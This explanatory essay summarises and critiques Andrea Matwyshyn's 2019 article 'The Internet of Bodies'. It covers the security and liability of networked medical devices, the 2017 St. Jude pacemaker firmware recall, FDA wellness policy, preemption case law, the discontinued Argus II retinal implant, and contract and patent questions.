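# Andrea Matwyshyn's "The Internet of Bodies" (2019): Law for Networked Devices On and Inside the Human Body

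## What the article argues and which devices it covers

Andrea Matwyshyn's *The Internet of Bodies*, published in the William & Mary Law Review in October 2019, examines the legal consequences of connecting human bodies to the internet. It starts from the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday objects, from toasters to cars, that connect to the internet. Matwyshyn defines the Internet of Bodies (IoB) as human bodies whose integrity and functioning rely at least partly on the internet and related technologies. Examples include a person with a networked pacemaker and a person who has swallowed a sensor that reports to a phone.

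Makers of connected products have shipped insecure software for years and have paid little in damages. American law in the last century avoided imposing liability for software, for fear of slowing innovation, and people whose data leaked have often struggled to persuade judges that they lost any money. Matwyshyn expects this to change because devices on and inside the body will have the same flaws as other connected products, but these flaws will injure people, and courts have long experience of compensating injury. She predicts some liability for software makers, but also years of uncertain, fact-heavy litigation, and she warns that blanket liability could damage medical innovation.

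Andrea Matwyshyn is a professor working on information security, health technology, consumer privacy and competition, according to her Penn State Dickinson Law profile, *Andrea M. Matwyshyn*. In 2014 she was senior policy advisor and academic in residence at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, according to *Andrea Matwyshyn*, a speaker biography from the security conference BSidesLV.

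Matwyshyn brought the term "Internet of Bodies" to lawyers in June 2016, at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. In *Bodies in the clouds*, the journalist Wendy Grossman recalls someone remarking in that discussion that a pancreas had never reported to the cloud before. By 2018 the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference had made the phrase its theme. In footnote 45, Matwyshyn credits earlier and looser uses in the technology press and elsewhere, including a 2014 article by Meghan Neal for the site Motherboard, and claims only to have first defined the term for law and policy. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, divided the credit the same way in a 2020 report, and barnoldlaw's *Internet of Bodies* (2020) reproduces the passage.

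In Part I of the article, Matwyshyn proposes near-term fixes in five areas of law: regulatory agencies, tort (civil suits over injury), contract, intellectual property, and secured transactions and bankruptcy. In Part II, she turns to philosophy and argues that lawmakers should protect heautonomy, a word she takes from Kant for the private deliberation that must precede free action. The evidence behind Part I is much firmer because its fixes mostly concern products that people already used in 2019, while the principle in Part II matters most for brain devices that were then in early development.

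She bases her forecast that the flaws will carry over on four habits of the IoT industry, which she gives joking names. "Better with Bacon" is the habit of adding an internet connection to products that hardly need one, as some restaurants put bacon on everything; each connection gives attackers another way in. "Magic Gadget" is trust in technology so complete that nobody plans for its failure. Her example is a Maryland hospital chain crippled in March 2016 by ransomware, malicious software that locks machines until the owner pays. The attack impaired care at 10 hospitals and 250 clinics, and the chain had allegedly failed to fix vulnerabilities that security specialists had known about since 2007. "Builder Bias" is the rush to ship a product before securing it, and "Mandatory Soup" is the disappearance of less connected alternatives from the shops. The hospital attack hit computer networks,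 so it supports a forecast about implants only by analogy. The 2017 recall of a pacemaker over a security flaw is more direct evidence.

### Three generations of devices

Matwyshyn sorts Internet of Bodies devices into three generations by how far they extend into the body, and she writes that society was in the second generation in 2019.

Body external devices, such as fitness trackers and smart watches, sit on the body or attach to it from outside. Some schools have also put headbands on pupils that measure brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and signal to teachers and distant parents whether a child is allegedly paying attention. Matwyshyn notes that reviews of the science behind one such product were mixed at best, yet its maker announced plans to collect data on more than a million students. She also considers who decides whether someone wears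 a device, because a school or an employer can make it compulsory, and the wearer then can't simply take it off.

Body internal devices lie at least partly inside the body or break the skin. In November 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices in the United States, approved Abilify MyCite, a "digital pill" with a sensor that records that the patient has taken the medicine. A year earlier it had approved the first artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. A typical artificial pancreas combines a glucose monitor under the skin, an insulin pump, and software that controls how much insulin the pump delivers. Other body internal devices have no medical purpose. Some employers have held parties where staff receive microchips under the skin that can open a door or pay for a smoothie. Matwyshyn cites estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 people in the United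 States had some kind of chip.

Body melded devices connect the mind to outside computers. Most are injected or implanted brain interfaces that read signals from the brain and send signals back. Entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk want to use them to enhance healthy people, but in 2019 their actual uses were mainly medical. Some experts thought then that the full technology might be as little as ten years away.

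Matwyshyn's categories are looser than they look. She classes a classroom headband as body external, though it reads the brain. Her body internal examples include an implant that let a woman with Lou Gehrig's disease, who could not speak or move, type by imagining a movement of her hand, but she lists brain prosthetics in trials for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's as body melded. The scheme works well enough as a sketch of where the industry is heading, but it would cause problems as a legal classification, and regulators sort devices by purpose and risk instead.

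### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers want a system to have confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its information), integrity (nobody has tampered with its data or code), and availability (it works when someone needs it). Matwyshyn applies these three requirements to bodies. One example is a software-run insulin pump worn by someone with type 1 diabetes, who makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood.

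If confidentiality fails, a stranger can read the wearer's glucose levels and doses, and infer from them when the wearer eats and perhaps sleeps. An insurer might want that data to set premiums. The wearer loses privacy and possibly money, but is not physically harmed.

An integrity failure is far more dangerous. An attacker or a faulty update changes the glucose reading or the code that calculates the dose, and the pump may still seem to be working normally. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar until the wearer faints, has a seizure or dies. If the pump delivers too little, blood sugar rises over hours and can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

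When availability fails, the pump stops, and a wearer who does not notice or has no other supply of insulin is soon in danger. Matwyshyn imagines a remote attacker who disables an artificial pancreas and demands a ransom to turn it back on. Availability can also fail without an attacker. In early 2016, a monitoring computer went black for about five minutes during a heart procedure, while the patient was sedated, because anti-malware software had started a routine scan. The patient survived. The manufacturer blamed the hospital for configuring the software wrongly.

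Her thesis depends heavily on this distinction. The IoT plaintiffs who had trouble proving a loss were mostly complaining about privacy and security, often about leaked data. Failures of integrity and availability in a body-connected device cause harm that courts already know how to value. The thesis is therefore much weaker for pure leaks. When the fitness app Strava revealed the location of a military base through the movements of people wearing trackers, the security consequences were serious, but nobody had a bodily injury to sue over.

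Matwyshyn includes artificial intelligence among the "related technologies" in her definition and expects more bodies to be compromised, singly or en masse, as manufacturers build it into devices. Her fullest statement, in footnote 47, is that all her security concerns extend to the machine-learning components of IoB devices, and that machine learning brings further risks to the integrity of code, depending on what it does in the device. She leaves the details to a separate manuscript. One such risk in the pump might be a dosing model trained on patients unlike the wearer, which could get the dose wrong even if no one had tampered with it.

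### Medical device or wellness product

Which agency regulates a device depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. The FDA has authority over medical devices, which federal law defines as products their makers intend to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the agency's full review. Devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market can take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance. Low-risk lifestyle products, known as "general wellness" devices, can be sold without either.

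The FTC is the main agency overseeing wellness products. It polices unfair and deceptive practices, and usually acts after a product is on sale. It is also much smaller than the FDA. Matwyshyn gives 2018 staff figures of 1,114 for the FTC and 17,468 for the FDA.

Her best illustration is a swallowable capsule that researchers in Australia were developing to measure gases in the gut and send the results to a phone. A company that sold the capsule to diagnose a bowel disorder would be selling a medical device. If the company sold it to healthy people curious about how meals affect them, the company could try to call it a wellness product, though the hardware and any security holes would be the same. In *The 'Internet of Bodies' Is Here. Are Courts and Regulators Ready?*, a Wall Street Journal essay, Matwyshyn (2018) posed the harder case of a vitamin pill that also tracks sleep. The FDA replied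 that it does not comment on how it might regulate hypothetical devices.

FDA issued its current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), on January 6, 2026 to replace a version from September 2019. The basic test has not changed. The maker must intend the product only for general wellness, and the product must pose a low risk. In *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), the law firm Loeb & Loeb also finds the formal definition intact but sees more leeway over which products may qualify.

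The leeway is for wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without piercing the skin, for instance with an optical sensor. These may now count as wellness products, under fairly strict conditions. The maker may not offer the device as a substitute for an authorised medical device or have it steer the user towards a particular treatment, and any values that look like clinical ones need validation. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn tracker that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse. Another law firm, Honigman, connects the change with the agency's recent dispute with WHOOP, which sells a wrist strap, in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*.

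Software and hardware escape regulation in different ways, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. Congress has removed software that serves only a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device. For physical products, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, so it could become stricter later without new legislation. Covington also warns that the revised guidance introduces new ambiguities.

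So the line has moved for body external devices, but a product that pierces the skin or a mucous membrane, or that a doctor implants, is still not low risk under the policy, whatever its maker claims. The FDA gives the example of a wearable that measures glucose through tiny needles and tells healthy users how they respond to food. The maker is making a wellness claim, but the product does not qualify because the needles break the skin. A device that electrically stimulates the nervous system to improve memory does not qualify either, because of the stimulation. This answers part of Matwyshyn's worry, since the maker of an implant or a two-way brain interface cannot use this policy to avoid review by making lifestyle claims.

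A product that fails the wellness test isn't necessarily a medical device. A chip that opens an office door, for example, treats no disease. Unless the FDA decides that the chip affects the body's structure or function, the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles hazards in ordinary goods, continue to oversee it.

Swallowed sensors are also still hard to classify. A capsule that passes through the gut pierces nothing, and whether it counts as implanted is at least arguable. The wellness label is harder for its maker to claim because the FDA excludes any technology that may endanger users without specific controls, and tells makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, as it has done with digital pills since 2012. The status of a vitamin pill that tracks sleep is as unclear as it was in 2018, because the policy does not apply to dietary supplements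 or to products that combine a device with a drug.

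## The pacemaker recalled for a security flaw: regulators and injury suits

On August 23, 2017, the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had recently bought. Six days later, the FDA announced the update as a recall. The FDA uses that term for corrections too, and no patient had to have a pacemaker removed. Both the agency and Abbott advised against removal. Matwyshyn calls this the first FDA recall of a device solely over information security, and RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, also calls it the first over cybersecurity risk.

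CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's notice. The flaw affected 465,000 pacemakers implanted in patients in the United States. Someone with commercially available equipment could send a pacemaker new commands that would drain its battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way.

CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws. They correspond fairly closely to integrity, availability and confidentiality. An attacker could get past the check on who may send the pacemaker commands (severity 7.5 out of 10). The pacemaker also accepted any number of radio "wake-up" commands, so an attacker could wear down the battery by repeating them (5.3). Two of the models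 sent patient information unencrypted (3.1). The scores fall in the order one would expect from Matwyshyn's argument, with the data leak lowest.

They also describe a rather limited threat. The attacker had to be highly skilled and within radio range of the patient, and although researchers had demonstrated the attack, nobody had published the code for it. Because these flaws could hurt only one person at a time, they give little support to Matwyshyn's fear of many bodies being compromised at once. According to RAPS, however, the original research had also raised the possibility that hackers could reach patients' home transmitters remotely.

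The firmware update that fixed the flaw had its own risks. Patients had to visit a clinic, where the update took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA gave failure rates based on St. Jude's earlier updates: 0.161% for an incomplete update that restored the old firmware, 0.023% for loss of the device's settings and 0.003% for complete loss of function. At those rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would have left about 749 with the old firmware, 107 without their settings and 14 not working.

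For a single patient, the worst of these outcomes, complete pacemaker failure, has odds of about 1 in 33,000. If a failure were equally harmful whatever its cause, the update would be worth having only if the chance of a disabling attack over the rest of the device's life were higher than that. In practice, a smaller chance of attack would justify the update, because a failure during the update happens in a clinic, where staff can respond, and the FDA suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker have the update where temporary pacing was available. Patients and doctors still had to weigh the two risks, and the FDA left them to discuss the decision at the next regularly scheduled visit. Matwyshyn writes that the notice told patients to see their doctors immediately, which makes the danger sound more urgent than the FDA judged it to be.

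### The short seller

Matwyshyn writes that the manufacturer, St. Jude, first denied the problem and sued the security researcher who had found it. She also leaves out that the researcher, a company called MedSec, had a financial interest in St. Jude's share price going down.

MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, instead of reporting them to St. Jude, according to SecurityWeek. Muddy Waters was known for short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Its founder, Carson Block, hired MedSec as a consultant and agreed to pay a licensing fee plus a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016). The two firms made the findings public on August 25, 2016, and St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. St. Jude had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott for $25 billion, according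 to Fortune (2016), so the disclosure came at a bad time for the company. St. Jude sued in September, asking for damages and the defendants' profits, according to Carrier Management (2016).

Researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed the report on MedSec's findings within days and concluded that it had not proved the flaws existed, according to Pressman (2016), in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*. That autumn the cryptographer Matthew Green joined a team that independently validated some of the flaws, according to his *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The FDA then confirmed vulnerabilities in the pacemakers, and CISA credited MedSec with finding them. Abbott eventually settled with Muddy Waters, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017).

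The lawsuit is weaker evidence than it looks that the industry punishes people for reporting flaws, because St. Jude never got a private warning it could have acted on and was suing people who stood to profit if its stock fell. But the company had denied a problem that turned out to be real, and patients waited a year for the pacemaker update.

### Three bad habits, checked against the case

The pacemaker is a poor example of "Better with Bacon", the habit of adding connections that a product hardly needs. Its radio link lets doctors monitor and adjust a device they can't otherwise reach, and the FDA pointed out in the same notice that wireless technology can make care safer and more timely. Dick Cheney's implanted defibrillator better supports Matwyshyn's wider point that a less connected device is sometimes the better choice. She calls this the "Adama Principle", after the captain in *Battlestar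 Galactica* whose ship survives an attack because he has kept it off the network. In 2007 Cheney, then vice president, had his doctor disable the defibrillator's wireless function because he feared that an attacker might use it to kill him. Few patients know enough to ask for the same or have the influence to get it. Most are also unlikely to be targeted for assassination, and an ordinary patient who gave up remote monitoring would lose a known benefit to guard against an attack that nobody is known to have suffered.

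The attacks on hospitals are better evidence of "Magic Gadget", the failure to plan for failure, than the implants are. Staff at the Maryland hospital chain hit by ransomware in 2016 described a "chaotic environment" and a threat to patient safety. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disabled thousands of administrative computers in Britain's National Health Service. Matwyshyn cites an official count of some 19,494 cancelled appointments, including urgent cancer referrals for at least 139 patients. These attacks put patients at risk without affecting any device in their bodies. St. Jude's engineers had planned for some failures, since the pacemaker could fall back on a basic rhythm during an update. But they had not planned for malicious attacks, or they would have limited the wake-up commands.

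The case best fits "Builder Bias", shipping products before securing them. By 2012 security researchers knew that an attacker might be able to compromise a pacemaker remotely, and in 2013 the Department of Homeland Security warned of medical devices with built-in fixed passwords. The recall came four years later. The new firmware required any device contacting the pacemaker to prove it was authorised and restricted the commands the pacemaker would accept by radio, both ordinary precautions. The pacemaker could at least be repaired, which Matwyshyn notes is not true of many IoT products.

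### What became of the proposals

When Matwyshyn wrote, the FDA's main tools for device security were two guidance documents, one from 2014 on devices submitted for approval and one from 2016 on devices already in use. She thought the first did not go far enough. It did not discuss outside audits or penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a product, and it suggested encryption only "where appropriate".

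Congress went further in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers any new "cyber device", meaning roughly one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, supply patches, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the code. In June 2025, the FDA issued final guidance explaining how it applies these duties.

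| Proposal | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public, searchable disclosure of code components and outside audits before approval | Partly adopted | Makers must list components for the FDA, but the law does not make the lists public or require an outside audit |
| "Security parity" for devices cleared through 510(k) | Partly adopted | Section 524B covers these devices, and the FDA considers security when it compares a device with its predecessor; there is no implied warranty |
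| Incident reports from security researchers | Partly adopted | Makers must plan for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities; the law adds no researchers' channel to the FDA's injury-reporting system |
| Independent forensic analysis after an injury | Not adopted | Section 524B gives patients and families no right to examine the code |
| Joint FTC-FDA enforcement team with power to make rules and impose fines | Not adopted | Section 524B strengthened the FDA alone |
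| Product-safety rules for body-connected consumer goods | Not adopted | The Consumer Product Safety Commission was down to one sitting member by late August 2025 |
| Reliable internet access, protected from throttling | Not adopted | The Federal Communications Commission restored net neutrality in April 2024; a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025 |

The proposals that succeeded, even in part, are all ones the FDA could add to a review it already carried out. Matwyshyn wanted the component lists to be public so that patients and doctors could compare products and outsiders could check the makers' statements. The FDA's guidance recommends that makers share the lists with users. This helps a hospital, which can look up whether a newly discovered flaw affects its pumps, much more than it helps a patient choosing between two implants.

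Security parity was perhaps the weakest of Matwyshyn's ideas for the FDA. A maker using the 510(k) route would implicitly promise that its new device was as safe as its earlier ones and introduced no new risks. But if the earlier device was easy to break into, the new one could be just as easy to break into and still meet that standard. Section 524B is better because it requires reasonable assurance of security, however secure the earlier device was.

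The lack of a right to a forensic analysis matters more. After an injury, the maker usually holds the source code, the logs and the expertise to read them. Matwyshyn would have made access for the FDA, the patient or a dead patient's family a condition of approval, and would have stopped makers and insurers from using contracts or intellectual property to block it. A copyright exemption lets researchers test device code, but it does not require companies to hand over their records. Without access, a family may never learn whether a pacemaker stopped because of disease, a bug or an attack. Some attacks may therefore go unidentified, which makes a low count of known attacks slightly less comforting than it seems.

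Outside the FDA, the article's plans depended on agencies with less power over products before sale. The FTC had brought about sixty data-security cases when Matwyshyn wrote, and she wanted Congress to let the new joint team write rules and levy fines, so that no product would fall outside both agencies' definitions. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not use one of its main court powers to win money back for consumers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had almost no record in this area. When Matwyshyn searched its news releases, "software" returned no results and "hardware" returned only a 1984 notice about cribs.

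Matwyshyn bases her argument for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not slow or favour particular traffic, on the need for patches. She imagines an emergency fix too large to reach patients on a cheap internet plan, while malware spreads among their unpatched devices. That could happen with a device that updates itself at home, but the 2017 pacemaker update required a visit to a clinic, so the distance to a cardiologist mattered more to patients than bandwidth.

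### Who can sue, and over what

Section 524B applies before anyone is injured, but Matwyshyn expected the bigger change to come in court, after injuries. The recall did not test this prediction, because a patient whose pacemaker was vulnerable but worked perfectly has no physical injury and is in much the same position as someone whose data leaked.

No confirmed case of a patient injured by a deliberate attack on an implant came to light in the six years after the article appeared. But software has injured people without an attacker. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app that works with its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and each restart increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down early and stopped delivering insulin. By mid-April 2024 the FDA had received 224 reports of injury and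 none of death. An attacker could have drained the batteries of the St. Jude pacemakers in a similar way, by sending repeated wake-up commands. Matwyshyn correctly forecast that bad code would injure people, but so far the evidence points to careless engineering more than to hackers.

Whether an injured user can win damages depends heavily on how the device reached the market. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and a jury verdict under state law can count as such a requirement. Two Supreme Court cases define how far this rule, called preemption, extends.

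Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. She blamed the wire that carries the signal to the heart, which had come to market through 510(k). The Supreme Court let her claims proceed. In a 510(k) review, the FDA checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one, so it had not set safety requirements for this design that a state could contradict. The Court noted that such a review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

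*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the manufacturer won by eight votes to one. The Court held that once the FDA has approved a specific design and label in full review, a state jury may not find that the maker should have used a safer design or label. A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, but must show that the maker broke a federal requirement and that state law imposes the same duty.

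Matwyshyn discusses *Lohr* but never cites *Riegel*, which was decided in 2008, eleven years before her article came out. She does warn that preemption is a "material obstacle" and says that makers of devices in Class III, the FDA's highest risk class, have more protection. But her source for the latter claim is a 1995 article, and it ties the protection to the device's class. The protection actually depends on how the device was reviewed, and the wire in *Lohr* was itself a Class III device. She describes courts as divided, but since *Riegel* the question has been much less open for fully reviewed devices than this suggests. Nearly all the device rulings she lists on either side are from before 2008.

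This is the largest weakness in her prediction, because pacemakers, defibrillators and cochlear implants normally need premarket approval, and their failure can do the most damage. If someone had used the St. Jude flaws to injure a patient, the patient would naturally have argued that a reasonable company would have designed a more secure pacemaker, but *Riegel* mostly rules out that claim. Section 524B may allow some suits, because a maker that ignores its patching duties is breaking federal law. The patient would still need a matching duty in state law, since the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot simply enforce the FDA's rules themselves.

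Her forecast holds up better for devices that reach the market with less scrutiny. Matwyshyn recognized that a lower risk class gets a product on sale sooner but leaves its maker more exposed in court. Fitness trackers get no FDA review, so their makers cannot invoke *Riegel*. She also expected variation between states and long arguments over facts, and the older pacemaker cases are a fair guide to both. Plaintiffs in those cases brought claims including negligence, failure to warn, and fraud. Some courts treated pacemakers as "unavoidably unsafe" products, which a maker may sell with proper warnings even though no one can make them entirely safe.

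Suits can also fail before a court reaches those questions. The batteries in some of St. Jude's defibrillators ran down early without any attack, and the company linked two deaths to the defect. A health payer sued over the devices, but Abbott got out of the case by arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over it, MassDevice reported.

It is also unclear whether strict product liability covers apps. This form of liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it applies to products, which American courts have traditionally thought of as physical things. Code inside a pacemaker is part of a physical product, but a phone app that controls a pump is harder to classify. Recent rulings have moved towards including software. In November 2023, a federal judge in California hearing claims that social media had harmed young users considered each feature separately, asking whether it resembled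 a defect in a physical product, instead of giving one answer for all of them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about a chatbot app's design to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the suicide of a teenager who had used the app. Both were early rulings on whether a case could continue, so they show the direction of the law but do not settle it.

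The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it is defective, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the maker owes the victim.

European patients and insurers could already bring claims over implants more easily. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases German health insurers brought against Boston Scientific, that pacemakers and defibrillators from a group with a potential defect could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The maker could then have to pay for replacement surgery. The insurers faced no equivalent of *Riegel*. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after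 December 9, 2026, so people who already have implants will remain under the older rules.

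## The eye implant whose maker withdraws support: contract, patents, bankruptcy and body data

Abbott could fix the recalled pacemakers because it was still in business and still supported them. In a recurring hypothetical, Matwyshyn asks what happens to the wearer of a device when its maker loses interest, loses a patent suit or goes bankrupt. The device is a "smart" contact lens, injected into the eye, that runs on software its maker updates over the internet. Google had patented an injectable lens with its own antenna, but the product was still hypothetical when she wrote.

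### A product that ends when its maker chooses

Matwyshyn discusses the loss of a maker's support under "Mandatory Soup", the last of the four IoT habits. The name comes from a guest at a set-menu wedding dinner who can't easily reach the wine behind a bowl of soup she doesn't want. Shoppers have a similar problem because makers keep dropping the less connected versions of their products. Matwyshyn thought new cars without location tracking and several licence agreements were quickly becoming impossible to find.

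Buyers also can't tell what a connected product will really cost. Two products may have similar prices even though one will last five years less because its maker will stop supporting it sooner. Matwyshyn calls this "obsolescence through adhesion". A contract of adhesion is a standard form that the customer can only take or leave, and here it lets the maker end support when it likes. The maker can act on that right because it controls the software. She suggests the FTC could treat egregious cases as an unfair trade practice. In 2024, FTC staff still found no stated support period on the product pages of nearly 89% of the 184 connected products they examined.

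Matwyshyn's real-world example is Revolv, which made a hub for controlling a home's lights, alarms and doors. Nest, Google's smart-home company, bought the firm in 2014. Two years later Revolv announced that it would shut down its service, allegedly because of how the company was allocating resources. The shutdown made the hubs customers had bought useless.

Suppose the lens maker does the same, citing terms the wearer clicked through when she downloaded the software. She can have the lenses taken out, which costs money and may damage her eyes. She can keep them and live with code that may malfunction and that nobody will patch against attackers. Or she can buy the newer model and have another procedure. The maker has a financial reason to end support early because some wearers would buy the newer model.

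Something close to this happened to more than 350 people with an Argus II, a retinal implant made by the California company Second Sight. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a small processor, which signaled electrodes on the retina, giving people blinded by an inherited disease a crude sense of light and dark. In 2013 the Argus II became the first artificial vision device to win FDA approval, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. Second Sight began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. In March 2020 the company announced it was laying off 84 of its 108 employees, BioWorld reported.

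The magazine IEEE Spectrum later tracked down some of the users. Second Sight had not warned them, and nobody could upgrade, support or easily repair their implants, according to a summary by the Northwest Science Writers Association. One of them, Ross Doerr, complained that the company contacted none of its patients after its 2020 difficulties, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*. Terry Byland, the only person with such implants in both eyes, told the magazine he was fine "as long as nothing goes wrong", as quoted by BioEdge. Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when it suddenly beeped and powered down while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and the patches of light she saw with it disappeared, according to Science Friday. A dead implant can also interfere with MRI scans.

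The FDA had required Second Sight to collect follow-up data from patients in its original trial for up to ten years after surgery, but agreed to end the requirement in 2020, according to a disclosure by Vivani Medical, the company's successor. Keeping the requirement would not have obliged anyone to repair the patients' implants.

Second Sight's planned merger with the French firm Pixium Vision fell through in 2021. In 2022 the company combined with Nano Precision Medical, a maker of drug implants, to form Vivani. Vivani's subsidiary Cortigent now handles the vision work and is developing a brain implant called Orion, while the Argus II remains discontinued. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports that Orion seems likely to move to another parent company. Vivani Medical (2026) told investors that the planned deal would finance Cortigent and make it a separate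 public company.

The philosopher Anders Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, compares the affair to the "bricking" of smart gadgets. The result was similar for users, but the cause was different. Second Sight ran short of money, and the hardware aged without spare parts. The Argus II did not depend on the internet, and the company did not switch it off under a licence term. Users couldn't even buy a newer model, the lens wearer's third option, because there was none. Yet Second Sight raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021, according to BioEdge, so an enforceable right to repairs might have helped users.

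### Goods with warranties, software "as is"

Whether users have such a right depends partly on contract law, which treats a lens and its software differently. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states adopt with variations, governs sales of goods. It adds implied warranties, which are promises the seller never wrote down. A merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer wants the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the goods must be fit for that purpose too.

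Software companies avoid these promises by licensing their code under end-user license agreements (EULAs), most of which supply the code "as is" and disclaim the buyer's remedies. Courts have been slow to limit such terms, though hardly anyone reads them. Matwyshyn notes that even Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted he doesn't always read them.

Matwyshyn draws the contrast a little too sharply. She writes that a buyer of goods usually keeps certain rights whatever the agreement's terms, but in most states a seller of goods, too, can disclaim the implied warranties. The UCC section she quotes in a footnote contains that exception.

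A connected product combines goods and software, and the maker can use its control of one to change the terms for the other. In 2017 the speaker company Sonos told customers that if they refused a new privacy policy, their devices might "cease to function". The same message to a lens wearer would put her eyesight at risk. Matwyshyn wants states to write implied warranties of security and privacy into every EULA and to make some remedies impossible to waive. She also wants courts to revive the older doctrines of duress and unconscionability. Duress lets a person escape a contract she accepted under an improper threat that left her no reasonable alternative. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate.

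Duress would suit the Sonos-style threat quite well, but it would not have helped Argus II users, because Second Sight wasn't demanding anything from them. Under the UCC, a buyer generally has four years from delivery to sue for breach of warranty, even if the defect shows up later, so someone who received an implant in 2014 would have run out of time before the 2020 layoffs. A warranty of security would need to include a duty to keep patching, or it would be useless against a flaw that researchers discover in year six. European contract law already makes sellers of digital goods responsible for updates.

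In 2022 the bodies that maintain the UCC amended it to address part of the problem of mixed products. Most courts had asked whether a deal was mainly about goods, then applied Article 2 in full or not at all, according to Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services*. But *Not So Good*, a law review article on smart goods, describes courts as divided over which test to use. The amendments define a "hybrid transaction" as a sale of goods combined with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of other property, according to a summary by the Washington State Legislature. A lens sold with licensed software fits that definition. Article 2 applies to the deal if the goods predominate, and its rules still cover the goods themselves if they don't.

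Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Proposes Adoption of 2022 UCC Amendments for Hybrid Transactions* gives the example of an air conditioner whose installation costs more than the machine. Under the amendments, the machine carries warranties that it would not have had under the old test. Likewise, a lens maker in a state with the new rule can't escape warranties on the physical lens by arguing that the customer was mainly paying for a data service. But the parties can agree otherwise, so the maker can add a clause to its form contract to avoid the rule. The maker can also still use "as is" terms, and the amendments create no warranty of security or privacy for the code.

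### Patents and copyright inside the body

A patent lawsuit may also force a maker to stop supporting a device. In another version of the hypothetical, a patent assertion entity (a company that acquires patents to enforce them) sues the lens maker over its code and wins. If the maker can't get or afford a licence, lenses already in people's eyes stop working. Matwyshyn cites a 2017 dispute that left Comcast customers unable to schedule recordings from their phones. She thinks judges in implant cases would have to choose between disabling a body part, ordering its surgical removal, and allowing it to keep running for a fee, in effect a compulsory licence. The most aggressive courts might treat the wearers as infringers.

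Courts are less likely to go to these extremes than Matwyshyn implies. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent holder who wins does not automatically get an injunction, and that judges must consider the public interest. Three years later, a federal court in Arizona cited that interest in allowing W. L. Gore's infringing blood-vessel grafts to stay on the market, and ordered Gore to pay continuing royalties. This was close to the compulsory licence that she presents as a future possibility.

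Import bans follow different rules and can be harsher. After the medical technology company Masimo won an import ban against Apple, Apple disabled blood-oxygen measurement on the watches it sold in the United States from January 2024. It restored a redesigned version in August 2025. People who had bought their watches earlier never lost the feature.

Matwyshyn offers a dispute from the 1990s as a model for reform. Samuel Pallin, a surgeon, sued another surgeon, Jack Singer, over a patented cataract incision that healed without stitches. After a public outcry, Congress passed a law in 1996 that protects medical practitioners from damages and injunctions when they perform a patented procedure. Congress would have to write new language to extend this protection to implants, because the law does not cover the use of patented machines. It would not protect a doctor who implanted an infringing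 lens or the company running the lens's software. Congress could instead let devices already in the body keep working while the patent holder collects royalties.

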